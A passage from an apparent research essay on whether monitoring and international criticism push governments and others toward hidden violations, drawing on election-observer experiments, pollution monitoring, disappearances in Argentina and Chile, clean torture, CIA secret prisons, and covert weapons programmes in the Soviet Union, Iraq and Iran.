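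The evidence that fraud moved is weaker. *Election Observers and Electoral Fraud*, a 2013 abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that unobserved stations near observed ones were 75 percent more likely to experience fraud. In the 2016 manuscript, suspicious turnout in strongholds was only 2.4 points more common at unobserved stations when coverage was highest, and the researchers call these results statistically weak. The abstract of the published 2019 article, *Electoral fraud or violence*, states without qualification that parties relocated fraud in their strongholds. EGAP's *Brief 11*, a summary from a network of researchers who run field experiments, puts the increase in overvoting at 13 percent in districts with many observers. It concludes that observers reduced fraud overall, although parties relocated far more of it in their strongholds. These figures use different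 measures and comparisons, but the detailed results in the manuscript don't justify how firmly the two abstracts state the finding.

This experiment also comes close to testing whether monitoring changes the type of abuse. Asunka and colleagues argue that parties in closely contested constituencies have few places to move fraud, because rivals are watching, so they turn to intimidation, which needs less organisation. That would be substitution, but from secret abuse such as ballot stuffing to abuse that works by being seen, such as posting thugs outside a polling station. Human rights researchers worry about the opposite switch. Intimidation didn't rise overall as the number of observers increased, so the results fit a change of location better than a change from fraud to violence.

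### Election monitoring and damage to institutions

Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno's *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012) examined what happened to courts, newspapers and the civil service, which neither Ghanaian experiment measured. It used data on 144 countries from 1990 to 2007. Simpser and Donno argued that when capable foreign monitors make election-day cheating risky, incumbents manipulate elections earlier and by other means, such as packing courts or restricting the press. These methods could do more lasting damage than stuffing ballot boxes. They found that the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom were all worse on average after high-quality monitoring.

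Of the monitoring studies discussed here, Simpser and Donno's has the results that most resemble a switch to graver conduct under international scrutiny. But nobody assigned the monitors at random. Foreign monitors usually need an invitation, and a government may invite them because its elections already have a bad reputation. Monitoring organisations also choose which invitations to accept. Simpser and Donno tried to correct for this selection with several methods, including instrumental variables, which require assumptions that are harder to defend than those of a lottery.

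The result also doesn't establish substitution, because several mechanisms could produce it. A ruler who nearly loses a well-monitored election may attack judges and editors because he feels threatened, whether or not he gave up ballot stuffing. Restrictions on newspapers and courts are fairly visible too, although foreign monitors who arrive a few weeks before polling day may not count them as election fraud.

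In the Ghana experiments, researchers could be fairly sure that observers caused the changes, but they followed a narrow set of outcomes over a few days or weeks. In their observational study, Simpser and Donno looked at the wider harm that critics of monitoring fear, but with much less certainty about its cause.

### Air pollution on unwatched days

When monitoring follows a timetable, those being monitored can shift their conduct to other times as well as other places. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) concerns domestic environmental regulation in the United States, and involves no foreign critics or human rights abuse. Under the Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations measured particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that regulators announced in advance.

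A six-day monitoring cycle moves through the days of the week. If the monitored day is a Monday in one cycle, it is a Sunday in the next. Weekly patterns in traffic and factory work therefore can't explain a lasting difference between monitored and unmonitored days, and neither can the weather, which doesn't follow a six-day cycle.

Unlike most researchers who study hidden conduct, Zou could measure what happened when the official monitors were off, because satellites recorded pollution every day. He found that the air was about 1.6 percent cleaner on monitored days. The gap was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped to reduce emissions on those days.

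The official readings thus made the air look slightly cleaner than it was. Both monitored and unmonitored days fell under the same law, so the gap between them doesn't show that regulation failed. Air quality may have been better on both than it would have been without any monitoring.

### From polling stations to international criticism

Studies that assigned monitoring by lottery or schedule identify its effects well, and the people in them responded strategically and quickly. Party agents in Ghana adjusted within a 13-day registration period, and Schmidt found changes in the year of a review but not in the years around it. Governments under foreign criticism probably pay at least as much attention to what their critics can see as the people in these studies did to what their monitors could see.

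These studies provide weaker evidence of how often governments would switch to a different abuse. A party agent in Ghana could avoid an observer by taking a short bus ride, and a city could tell residents to drive less on a particular day. A government that replaces public shootings with disappearances needs secret prisons and officers who will keep quiet. The switching model predicts less switching when hiding abuse is much harder than committing it openly, so the shares displaced in Ghana are a poor guide to the offset share for killings.

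The form of scrutiny also differs. Observers and air monitors leave gaps that outsiders can identify in advance, and making inspections less predictable is an obvious remedy. A UN resolution or an Amnesty campaign has no timetable or list of unobserved districts. It tends to miss abuses that leave few witnesses or bodies, and a government can exploit that gap only by changing how it treats people.

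Zou could compare official readings with satellite images, and the researchers in Ghana could count names on registers from places no observer had visited. Nobody has a similar independent record of disappearances for every country and year. The nearest equivalents, such as Guatemala's police files, usually become available years later and only for some countries.

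## Historical cases: disappearances, torture without marks and secret prisons

Declassified cables, court testimony and interviews with former officials sometimes reveal why a government chose one method of repression over another, which studies based on annual scores or lotteries can't do. A cable may record what officers were worrying about a month before they seized power, or a general may explain decades later why his men hid the bodies. Dates also help, because a method that officials used before the criticism began can't have started as a response to it.

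Officials' explanations for switching to hidden violations may be unreliable, because officials tend to give them after losing power and prefer motives that make them look rational. Historians also study countries where something notorious happened, so their cases can show that a government switched but not how often governments do so.

### Argentina after 1976

Argentina's armed forces overthrew President Isabel Perón on 24 March 1976 and ruled until 1983. Soldiers and police abducted people, tortured them in secret detention centres and killed most of them. The country's truth commission documented 9,089 disappearances, according to *On 30th Anniversary of Argentine Coup* (Osorio, Novaro and Dinges, 2006). A Chilean agent in Buenos Aires reported in July 1978 that Argentine military intelligence had counted 22,000 dead and disappeared since 1975.

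One explanation for the secrecy is that the Argentine generals wanted to kill their opponents without suffering the isolation they had seen Chile's military face. The officers who took power in Chile in September 1973 bombed the presidential palace, filled the national stadium with prisoners and shot many people with little attempt at concealment. Foreign governments and the UN condemned them.

Open killing was the older practice in Argentina. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5637 From the Embassy in Argentina to the Department of State* notes that terrorism and counterterrorism "regularly left bodies in the streets" well before the coup. The Argentine Anticommunist Alliance, or Triple A, a death squad backed by the government and police, did much of this killing. Foreign critics were focused on Chile at the time, so the Argentine officers were preparing for criticism they expected but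 had not yet received.

In February 1976, the planners of Argentina's coup asked a Foreign Ministry official to study how they could avoid trouble with the United States over human rights. A note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1186 From the Embassy in Argentina to the Department of State* records the request. The official warned them that they would have problems if they started executing people. The officers replied that some executions might be necessary, but that they wanted to limit the damage. *Videla's confession* (Reato, 2026), an extract from a book based on interviews with General Jorge Rafael Videla, the first president of the military government, describes this exchange. The American ambassador, Robert Hill, found it encouraging that the planners were thinking about human rights at all.

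Eight days before the coup, the navy's commander, Admiral Emilio Massera, promised Hill that the military would not follow Pinochet's example in Chile. He also asked for the names of good American public relations firms. Massera was plainly worried about getting a reputation like Chile's, but he promised that the military would act legally, so his words are weak evidence about why it chose disappearance.

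An American cable from 23 June 1976, during the period of the worst killing, comes much closer. It reports the view of Israeli diplomats that the Argentine military had decided long before the coup to eliminate its opponents, and that the only open question had been how to do so while drawing less of the foreign criticism that had isolated Chile. The diplomats added that the government let its security forces use whatever methods they liked, as long as it could plausibly deny responsibility. This is almost exactly the explanation in question, but the cable is an American summary of what Israeli diplomats believed about Argentine officers.

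Two of the generals later gave the motive themselves. Ramón Díaz Bessone, who had been a corps commander and a minister, told a French documentary maker that the army could not have executed 7,000 people publicly. He recalled the Pope's protests when Franco's Spain executed three, and said that "the world would have fallen in on us", according to MercoPress' *The Confession* (2003). (Spain had in fact shot five militants, in September 1975, six months before the Argentine coup.)

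In nine prison interviews with Reato between October 2011 and March 2012, Videla admitted to 7,000 or 8,000 deaths (Palacios, 2012). He said that the army had a large number of prisoners whom it could neither take to court nor shoot, and that it made them disappear to prevent protests "in this country and abroad".

Both men had reasons to present mass murder as the answer to a practical dilemma, and Videla was speaking 35 years after the event. Their accounts also aren't fully independent of the cables, since an Argentine newspaper had published some of them in 1998. But the cables were written in 1976, so they don't have the problems of late testimony, and they support the same conclusion. Together, the cables and the two accounts are good evidence that fear of foreign criticism was one reason for the secrecy.

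### What else explains the Argentine method

Fear of criticism doesn't explain how disappearances began. According to Videla, they started under Perón's civilian government, and the junta never met to adopt them as a policy. He said local commanders ordered them and he tacitly authorised them by punishing nobody. This is hard to reconcile with the Israeli diplomats' belief that the decision was taken long before the coup. On either account, officers were expanding a method they already had.

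The change was also incomplete. Gunmen murdered two exiled Uruguayan politicians in Buenos Aires in May 1976 and left their bodies in a car. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3462 From the Embassy in Argentina to the Department of State*, Hill asked Washington for permission to warn the Foreign Minister that the death squads were damaging Argentina's image abroad. In August, police killed thirty prisoners near Pilar and left the remains by a road. If the government had fully controlled the killers and had cared most about avoiding foreign criticism, it would have stopped such killings sooner.

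The officers' decision to kill prisoners instead of jailing them was separate from their decision to do it secretly. Díaz Bessone defended the killing by arguing that a later constitutional government would have freed the prisoners, who would then have taken up arms again. In The Foreign Service Journal (2006), an American diplomat recounts hearing a similar explanation from an Argentine contact about exiles whom the military had captured abroad, though the diplomat did not necessarily believe it. The fear had some basis, because an amnesty had emptied the jails of guerrillas in May 1973. But it does not explain the secrecy, since an amnesty could not have reversed public executions either.

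French military teaching is a stronger rival explanation, because it could also account for the secrecy. From 1958, French officers in Buenos Aires taught methods their army had developed in Indochina and Algeria, according to *Junta Geopolitics 1979* (2024). Roger Trinquier, the best-known theorist of this school, recommended torture to locate subversives and wrote that an army must annihilate them. During the battle for Algiers in 1957, French troops abducted people, interrogated them and disposed of the bodies. Paul Teitgen, a senior police official in the city, counted about 3,000 missing.

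Argentine officers could therefore have learned disappearance as part of a set of French methods, without considering Chile. Secret arrest also has a military use, which Videla mentioned too. It keeps a prisoner's comrades from learning that they are in danger. But that need for secrecy fades after a few weeks, so it doesn't explain why the army dropped prisoners into the sea. The French methods may themselves have been a response to scrutiny, because the French army in Algiers had to worry about newspapers and a parliament in Paris.

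The concealment was aimed largely at Argentines. Videla spoke repeatedly of keeping society from noticing. The truth commission argued in its 1984 report, *Nunca Más*, that relatives kept quiet as long as they hoped to see the missing person alive. Yet soldiers sometimes abducted people in broad daylight to show other dissidents what awaited them. This combination of local fear and outside doubt makes disappearance attractive in the switching model.

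Fear of later trials is harder to date. In 1983, the commander-in-chief's staff wrote that it would allow no review of what the military had done, according to a document described by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. The regime was collapsing by then, so the document is poor evidence of what officers feared in 1976. Argentine officers' belief that nobody could prosecute them without a body is better evidence, though it concerns judges more than foreign critics.

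### How long the denials worked

Argentine denials misled American officials for a while. In 1976, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that Videla's government was not involved in the killings, according to the National Security Archive. The embassy later objected to that view, but its own review in August 1976 had been fairly similar. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 05637 From the Embassy in Argentina to the Department of State* (1976) shows that the review found security forces responsible for most abuses but judged that their actions did not appear to reflect official policy. Washington had asked for the review because scrutiny of Argentina was rising quickly.

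By March 1978 the embassy had changed its assessment. In the U.S. State Department's *The Problem of Those Who Disappeared* (1978), diplomats listed the government's five standard explanations for a missing person: he had gone underground, fled abroad, been killed by his own comrades, died unrecognisably in battle, or fallen victim to "excesses". They were convinced that most cases belonged in the last category and that security forces had executed these people. They also reported that the military gave individual units a high degree of independence, partly to protect operations from guerrilla infiltration and partly so that it could deny any particular operation.

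The embassy thus took about two years to attribute the disappearances with confidence. It then advised Washington against supporting demands for an account of the missing, arguing that they would be fruitless and would distract from improvements in arrest procedures. In terms of the switching model, the hidden violations had now been detected, but no penalty had followed.

Meanwhile the junta offered its critics visible progress. From December 1977 it published the names of about 2,900 of the 3,700 people it admitted to holding under emergency powers, and it freed some well-known prisoners. The embassy thought the government used individual releases to blunt American pressure. Someone who followed only the prisoners the junta acknowledged would have seen steady improvement.

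Osorio and colleagues judge that the Argentine repression drew less international attention than Pinochet's, although it killed far more people. Argentina had about two and a half times Chile's population, which explains part of the difference in deaths but not the difference in attention. They also credit Jimmy Carter's administration with pressing the junta to curtail its abuses, though by mid-1978 the killing had already peaked and most of the guerrillas were dead or in exile.

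### Chile and the recognition of disappearance

Massera's promise not to imitate Chile is odd in one respect, because Chile had also been making people disappear. Its National Commission on Truth and Reconciliation reported in 1991 that 2,279 people had died or disappeared for political reasons under military rule, including 957 who disappeared after their arrest.

The commission distinguished two periods. In the last months of 1973, scattered army and police units killed prisoners and often hid the bodies to cover up the killings. From 1974 to 1977, disappearance was a planned method, used mainly by the DINA, a new secret police force that chose its victims individually. Foreign criticism began soon after the coup, but the main UN measures came after the second period had begun. The General Assembly criticised Chile in November 1974, and the Commission on Human Rights set up a working group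 on the country in 1975.

Chile's move from open killing to planned disappearance looks like a switch to hidden violations, but UN condemnation can't have started it, and the evidence of motive is weaker than for Argentina. In July 1975, an obscure Argentine magazine and an obscure Brazilian newspaper named 119 missing Chileans who had supposedly died abroad in gun battles or been killed by their own comrades. The DINA, Chile's secret police, had planted the stories. Chilean officials clearly cared what outsiders thought about the missing, but the lists are evidence of concealment after the fact and don't establish why the DINA adopted disappearance as a method.

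A change of target explains the new method at least as well. Once the army controlled the country, it had little use for mass arrests. The DINA was hunting small underground parties, and it could catch more of their members if nobody knew whom it already held. In August 1977 Pinochet dissolved the DINA, after American investigators connected it to the assassination of the former minister Orlando Letelier in Washington. Disappearances became much rarer. Scrutiny may have helped reduce this hidden violation, although by then the DINA had destroyed much of the opposition it was set up to fight.

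Outsiders were slow to recognize disappearance as a distinct violation. In the 1970s, lawyers in Chile noticed that some of their imprisoned clients had disappeared, even though the security forces supposedly still held them. According to the University of Michigan's *Enforced Disappearances*, José Zalaquett and other Chilean lawyers had to work out what this meant before they could respond to it. Before the UN created a working group on disappearances in 1980, a monitor might have recorded such a case as a detention or not recorded it at all.

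The practice of disappearance is older, and evidently did not always begin as a response to foreign criticism. Guatemalan security forces and death squads carried out about 45,000 disappearances between the mid-1960s and 1996, according to CSIS's *Addressing the Continuing Phenomenon of Enforced Disappearances*. That campaign began before there was much international monitoring to evade. CSIS traces the practice back to the Nazi era. Under the "Night and Fog" decree of 1941, German forces took resistance suspects from occupied countries and refused to give any information about them, because the high command thought uncertainty would frighten the population.

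### Torture that leaves no marks

Unlike disappearance, which hides the victim, the torture methods that Darius Rejali studies in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) hide the injury. He calls torture "clean" if it causes severe pain but leaves few lasting marks, and he traces particular techniques through about a century of police and military records.

His argument depends on what a prisoner can prove. Without burns or broken bones to show a judge, doctor or reporter, a prisoner has only his word against that of several officers. So if judges and reporters start looking for injuries, interrogators who want to keep using pain have a reason to switch to methods that leave none. This is the switching model at the level of a single interrogation. Clean torture also takes more skill, which corresponds to the model's higher operating cost for hidden abuse.

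Rejali's main evidence is where and when clean techniques appeared. He finds them early and often in the police forces, armies and colonies of Britain, France and the United States, whose newspapers and courts could expose or challenge abuse. The Gestapo, which faced no such scrutiny, relied heavily on whips and clubs. Authoritarian governments adopted clean methods on a large scale in the later twentieth century, as Amnesty International and other groups began to monitor torture worldwide.

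American policing shows most directly how scrutiny can lead abusers to hide their violence. In 1931 the Wickersham Commission, a presidential inquiry, reported that police in many cities used violence to obtain confessions. It described officers choosing the rubber hose because it seldom left marks that a defence lawyer could show to a jury. The officers' motive is fairly clear, but they were worried about local courts and newspapers rather than foreign critics.

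Another possible cause is police training, though Rejali argues that soldiers and policemen mostly learned torture techniques from one another on the job. He rejects the claim that the CIA spread modern torture around the world through its manuals and courses, because many of the techniques are older than the CIA. He traces electric torture with a hand-cranked generator, for example, to French colonial police in Vietnam in the early 1930s, and from there to Algeria in the 1950s.

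That answer complicates his own theory. If techniques travel with the people who know them, a police force may adopt a clean method because a veteran brought it home, whether or not anyone is monitoring the cells. Rejali can reply that monitoring explains which imported methods survived. Testing this would require good records of torture in places with little monitoring, which are the least likely to have them. Clean torture leaves so little evidence that researchers know about it mainly where reporters and lawyers were free to collect testimony, which could explain some of its apparent connection with democracy.

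Clean methods may also bring a lighter penalty when they are discovered. In 1971, British forces in Northern Ireland subjected fourteen detainees to hooding, loud noise, stress positions and deprivation of sleep, food and drink. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1978 that this was inhuman and degrading treatment but not torture.

### Interrogation in Israel

James Ron applied similar reasoning to a single country in *Varying Methods of State Violence* (1997). He argued that as human rights norms became more important to Israel, it changed how it interrogated Palestinian detainees but did not give up coercion. Interrogators came to rely less on severe beatings and more on hooding, painful positions and sleep deprivation. The case is useful because it follows changes in one state's methods rather than comparing democracies with dictatorships.

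Israeli interrogation drew considerable foreign scrutiny, including a long investigation by London's *Sunday Times* in 1977 and attention from Amnesty and the Red Cross. But the best evidence of motive concerns Israel's own courts. In 1987, an official commission under the former Supreme Court president Moshe Landau found that General Security Service officers had lied to judges for sixteen years about how they obtained confessions. They lied because judges would otherwise have thrown the confessions out.

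The Landau Commission condemned the lying but allowed interrogators to use "a moderate measure of physical pressure", with the details set out in a secret annex. Interrogators then had official permission for some methods but not others, which is a strong rival explanation for the change Ron describes. Officers would have moved toward the permitted methods even if nobody abroad had been watching. The two explanations are hard to separate because a government trying to convince foreigners that it follows the law may also write rules its own judges can accept.

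The change in method soon drew scrutiny. Although the new methods left no marks, lawyers and human rights groups collected statements from hundreds of former detainees, whose matching accounts of the positions and hoods revealed a pattern. In 1999 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no legal authority to use these methods, though it left open a defence of necessity for individual interrogators.

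### CIA secret prisons and rendition

In August 2002, US Justice Department lawyers cited the Northern Ireland judgment and the Israeli ruling when they advised that the CIA could lawfully use harsh methods on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. The agency was already holding him in a secret prison in Thailand.

The CIA had not run its own prisons before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Since the mid-1990s it had helped to seize terrorism suspects abroad and hand them over to other governments, including Egypt's, a practice called rendition. Six days after the attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the agency to capture and detain suspects itself. The Senate Intelligence Committee studied the programme using the agency's cables and emails, and published a summary in December 2014. It identified 119 prisoners, at least 26 of whom did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. The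 CIA disputed much of the study, above all the finding that harsh interrogation had not produced unique intelligence.

The summary directly documents why the CIA chose secret sites. In March 2002, officers deciding where to hold Abu Zubaydah rejected US military custody partly because the military would have had to declare him to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits wartime prisoners. They also worried that the Guantánamo Bay naval base in Cuba was not secret enough, and that they might lose control of him to the military or the FBI. Guantánamo did have a legal advantage, because Justice Department lawyers had advised in December 2001 that American courts probably could not hear petitions from foreigners held there.

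Operational secrecy is the best rival explanation. The CIA didn't want al-Qaeda to know whom it had captured or what the prisoners might be revealing. This would justify a few weeks of silence, but the agency kept some prisoners hidden for more than four years, long after their capture was public knowledge.

Officials foresaw that the Red Cross and the courts would scrutinise prisoners in ordinary custody, so they built the secret prison system where neither could reach it. This was not substitution or displacement at first, because the CIA had no earlier prisons of its own to cut back or move. Studies that compare conduct before and after criticism can't detect this response, since there is no earlier conduct to compare. CSIS classes the secret detention as enforced disappearance, and the prisoners' families experienced it that way.

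One later move does fit the definition of displacement. In 2003 the CIA brought several prisoners to its own secret site at Guantánamo. Early in 2004 the Supreme Court was considering in *Rasul v. Bush* whether Guantánamo prisoners could petition American courts. Records from the time show that CIA and Justice Department officials discussed the risk that the five men then at the site would gain that right. Because of that risk, the agency had flown all five to prisons in other countries by April, and the same detention continued there. The Court ruled in June that Guantánamo prisoners could petition.

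### How outsiders found the prisons

The CIA flew its prisoners in civilian jets that belonged to front companies. Civilian aircraft need flight plans, landing permission and fuel, so the journeys left records with airports and air traffic controllers. Plane spotters also noted the jets' registration numbers. Reporters matched these records with the accounts of released prisoners who remembered when they had flown and for how long.

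In November 2005, Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA had prisons in several countries, including some in Eastern Europe. The newspaper withheld the European countries' names at the request of US officials, but Human Rights Watch named Poland and Romania within days, partly from flight records. Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, then investigated for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. His 2007 report concluded that both countries had hosted secret prisons between 2003 and 2005. He also found that false flight plans had disguised landings at a small Polish airport, with help from the Polish authorities.

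Bush acknowledged the CIA's secret prison programme in September 2006 and moved the fourteen prisoners it still held to Guantánamo, although the CIA briefly held two more people afterwards. According to the Senate summary, press coverage had made host governments unwilling to continue, and the agency was running out of places to hold prisoners.

Courts took years to rule on the CIA's abductions and secret prisons. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for abducting an Egyptian cleric in Milan, largely on the evidence of their mobile phone records. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for handing Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, to a CIA team that had mistaken him for someone else. The court's first judgment on a secret prison in Europe went against Poland in 2014, more than ten years after the first prisoner arrived there. Judgments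 against Romania and Lithuania followed in 2018. The United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court could rule only against the countries that had helped the CIA.

### Documented motives and mere sequences

| Case | Earlier practice | Scrutiny | Later practice | Evidence of motive | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Bodies left in public | Expected, after Chile's experience | Mass disappearance | Cables from 1976; two generals' later accounts | French doctrine |
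| Chile | Open killings, some hidden bodies | Foreign governments; main UN measures only after the change began | Planned disappearance by the DINA | Indirect: planted stories about the missing | Hunt for underground parties |
| US police | Violence that left injuries | Juries, lawyers and newspapers | Methods that seldom left marks | An official inquiry in 1931 | Methods learned on the job |
| Israel | More severe beatings | Foreign critics and Israeli courts | Positions, hooding and lack of sleep | Strong for courts, weaker for foreign critics | New official rules |
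| CIA, 2002 | Rendition to other governments | Expected from courts and the Red Cross | Secret prisons | The agency's internal records | Keeping captures from al-Qaeda |
| CIA, 2004 | Secret site at Guantánamo | A pending Supreme Court ruling | Secret prisons elsewhere | Internal discussions of the ruling | None of similar strength |

The CIA's move in 2004 is the best documented case, and the threat, the discussion and the flights all occurred within a few months. Argentina is the strongest case for the effect of international criticism in particular, because cables from the time confirm that the officers had foreign governments in mind. The evidence for Chile shows only a loose sequence of events. Rejali has good evidence of motive for some police forces, but his worldwide claim is based mostly on the order in which monitoring and clean torture spread.

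Knowing why a government switched to hidden violations does not prove that the switch cancelled the benefits of scrutiny, and only one of these accounts gives any indication of the size of the effect. Díaz Bessone thought that the army could not have shot 7,000 people in public. If he was right, the prospect of foreign outrage would have limited open executions and secrecy removed that limit, which would make Argentina's offset share large. But he was defending the secrecy when he said this, and nobody knows how many of the prisoners the army would have killed if it had been forced to kill them openly.

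## Weapons programmes under treaties and inspection

A secret weapons programme needs laboratories, special equipment and trained scientists for years, whereas a death squad needs little more than cars, guns and men who will keep quiet. This makes weapons programmes a closer parallel to frontier AI than torture or disappearance. The weapons may also matter a great deal to national defence, so a government has more reason to endure international pressure.

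Writers often fail to distinguish three kinds of pressure on weapons programmes: criticism, legal prohibition and physical attack. Criticism can damage a government's reputation or lose it aid or allies, but only if critics can establish what it did. A legal prohibition makes an activity a violation, but it may achieve little if nobody checks compliance, and it can leave a lawful way to reach the same goal. A physical attack destroys the facility itself, and the attacker has to know where the facility is but doesn't have to prove a violation. A government that expects bombing therefore has a reason to hide even its lawful sites.

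### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and violated it on a huge scale until the country dissolved. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

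Much of the illegal work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. The Soviet Union had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines, food supplements and protein, which gave the new laboratories a believable purpose. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Biopreparat actually answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 research and production sites. At least seven factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

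The Soviet germ weapons programme had been secret since 1928. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced in 1938 that his country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germ weapons against an aggressor, the civilian leaders considered it a gross indiscretion. The secret work grew after the 1972 treaty, but there was no open weapons work for the treaty to stop, so the case doesn't meet the definition of substitution.

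The Central Committee of the Communist Party approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. By then the Soviet Union had dropped its opposition to a treaty, so officials probably expected the ban. But Zilinskas attributes the decision mainly to scientific ambition and military rivalry. The old programme had stagnated in the 1960s, and the military command reportedly considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics and believed the party would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. The generals worried about American superiority and war with China.

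Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the United States was still making biological weapons, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The KGB told them so, and American agencies had spread the same story through a double agent until 1971. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that this deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

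The treaty made the programme more secretive. Zilinskas writes that the programme was classified above even nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. The treaty may also have made cheating more tempting, since a surprise weapon is more useful against countries that have disarmed and stopped preparing for it. No document from the time confirms that Soviet leaders reasoned this way. The Soviet files on the decision remain classified, and the Central Committee papers researchers have obtained date from 1986 to 1992. Most accounts of the decision come from Biopreparat scientists who were not senior enough to take part in it.

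An accident gave the first strong hint of the programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and moved production to Kazakhstan. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, Leitenberg to late October.)

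American and British officials then pressed the Soviet leadership in private, as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. Western aid for converting the Biopreparat plants to civilian work gave foreigners access to them, but Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2016. Because the pressure after 1989 was mostly private, the case doesn't show what public shaming would have achieved.

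### Nuclear tests after 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also led governments to test nuclear weapons less visibly, but the treaty allowed this. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders. They had discussed a complete ban, but Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections it would need.

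After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests than they had before it. An underground test produces no mushroom cloud and usually very little fallout for foreign aircraft to collect, but it shakes the ground, and seismologists can usually tell the shock from an earthquake. In the early 1960s the United States paid for a worldwide network of seismographs, largely to detect such tests better. Small explosions were harder to identify, and American experts argued for years about the size of the larger Soviet ones, but neither government could have kept a major testing programme secret.

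The new method was also much less harmful to bystanders. Atmospheric tests had spread radioactive strontium and iodine across whole continents, and public alarm about contaminated milk was one of the main reasons for the treaty. Rock traps most of the radioactivity from an underground explosion. Some tests leaked, including one in Nevada in 1970 that released a large radioactive cloud, but fallout from the three countries' tests fell sharply. (France and China did not sign, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.)

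Moving tests underground produced most of the treaty's benefit, because each underground test did less damage than one in the atmosphere. The treaty did less for people who wanted it to slow the arms race, because weapons designers could continue most of their work underground. The offset share was therefore small for fallout but large for the development of new warheads.

### Iraq after the attack on Osirak

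On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that Iraq would have found it hard to make a bomb at Osirak undetected. French technicians were always on site, and IAEA inspectors were to visit as often as every two weeks. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, the staff would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times. They would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have stopped delivering. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, had less faith in the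 inspections. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid.

After the Israeli attack on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which Iraq could produce at sites it had not declared to the IAEA. Jafar persuaded Saddam to remain in the NPT, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

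Iraq thus lost a visible route to a bomb and took a hidden one, but criticism had little to do with the change. The UN Security Council condemned Israel for the attack. Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israeli aggression, a motive that comes from being bombed rather than from a critical resolution. In the switching model, the attack increased Saddam's demand for a bomb and made it dangerous to have a nuclear site that Israel could find.

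Researchers disagree about how much the attack changed. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, in which case the attack would have enlarged and hidden an existing effort. His source for the order is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar". Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on newer Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, and forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, though she judges that it was close to being able to build one.

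### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. This sequence comes from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

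Inspectors then regained some access. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and in November the IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many of the undamaged sites. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

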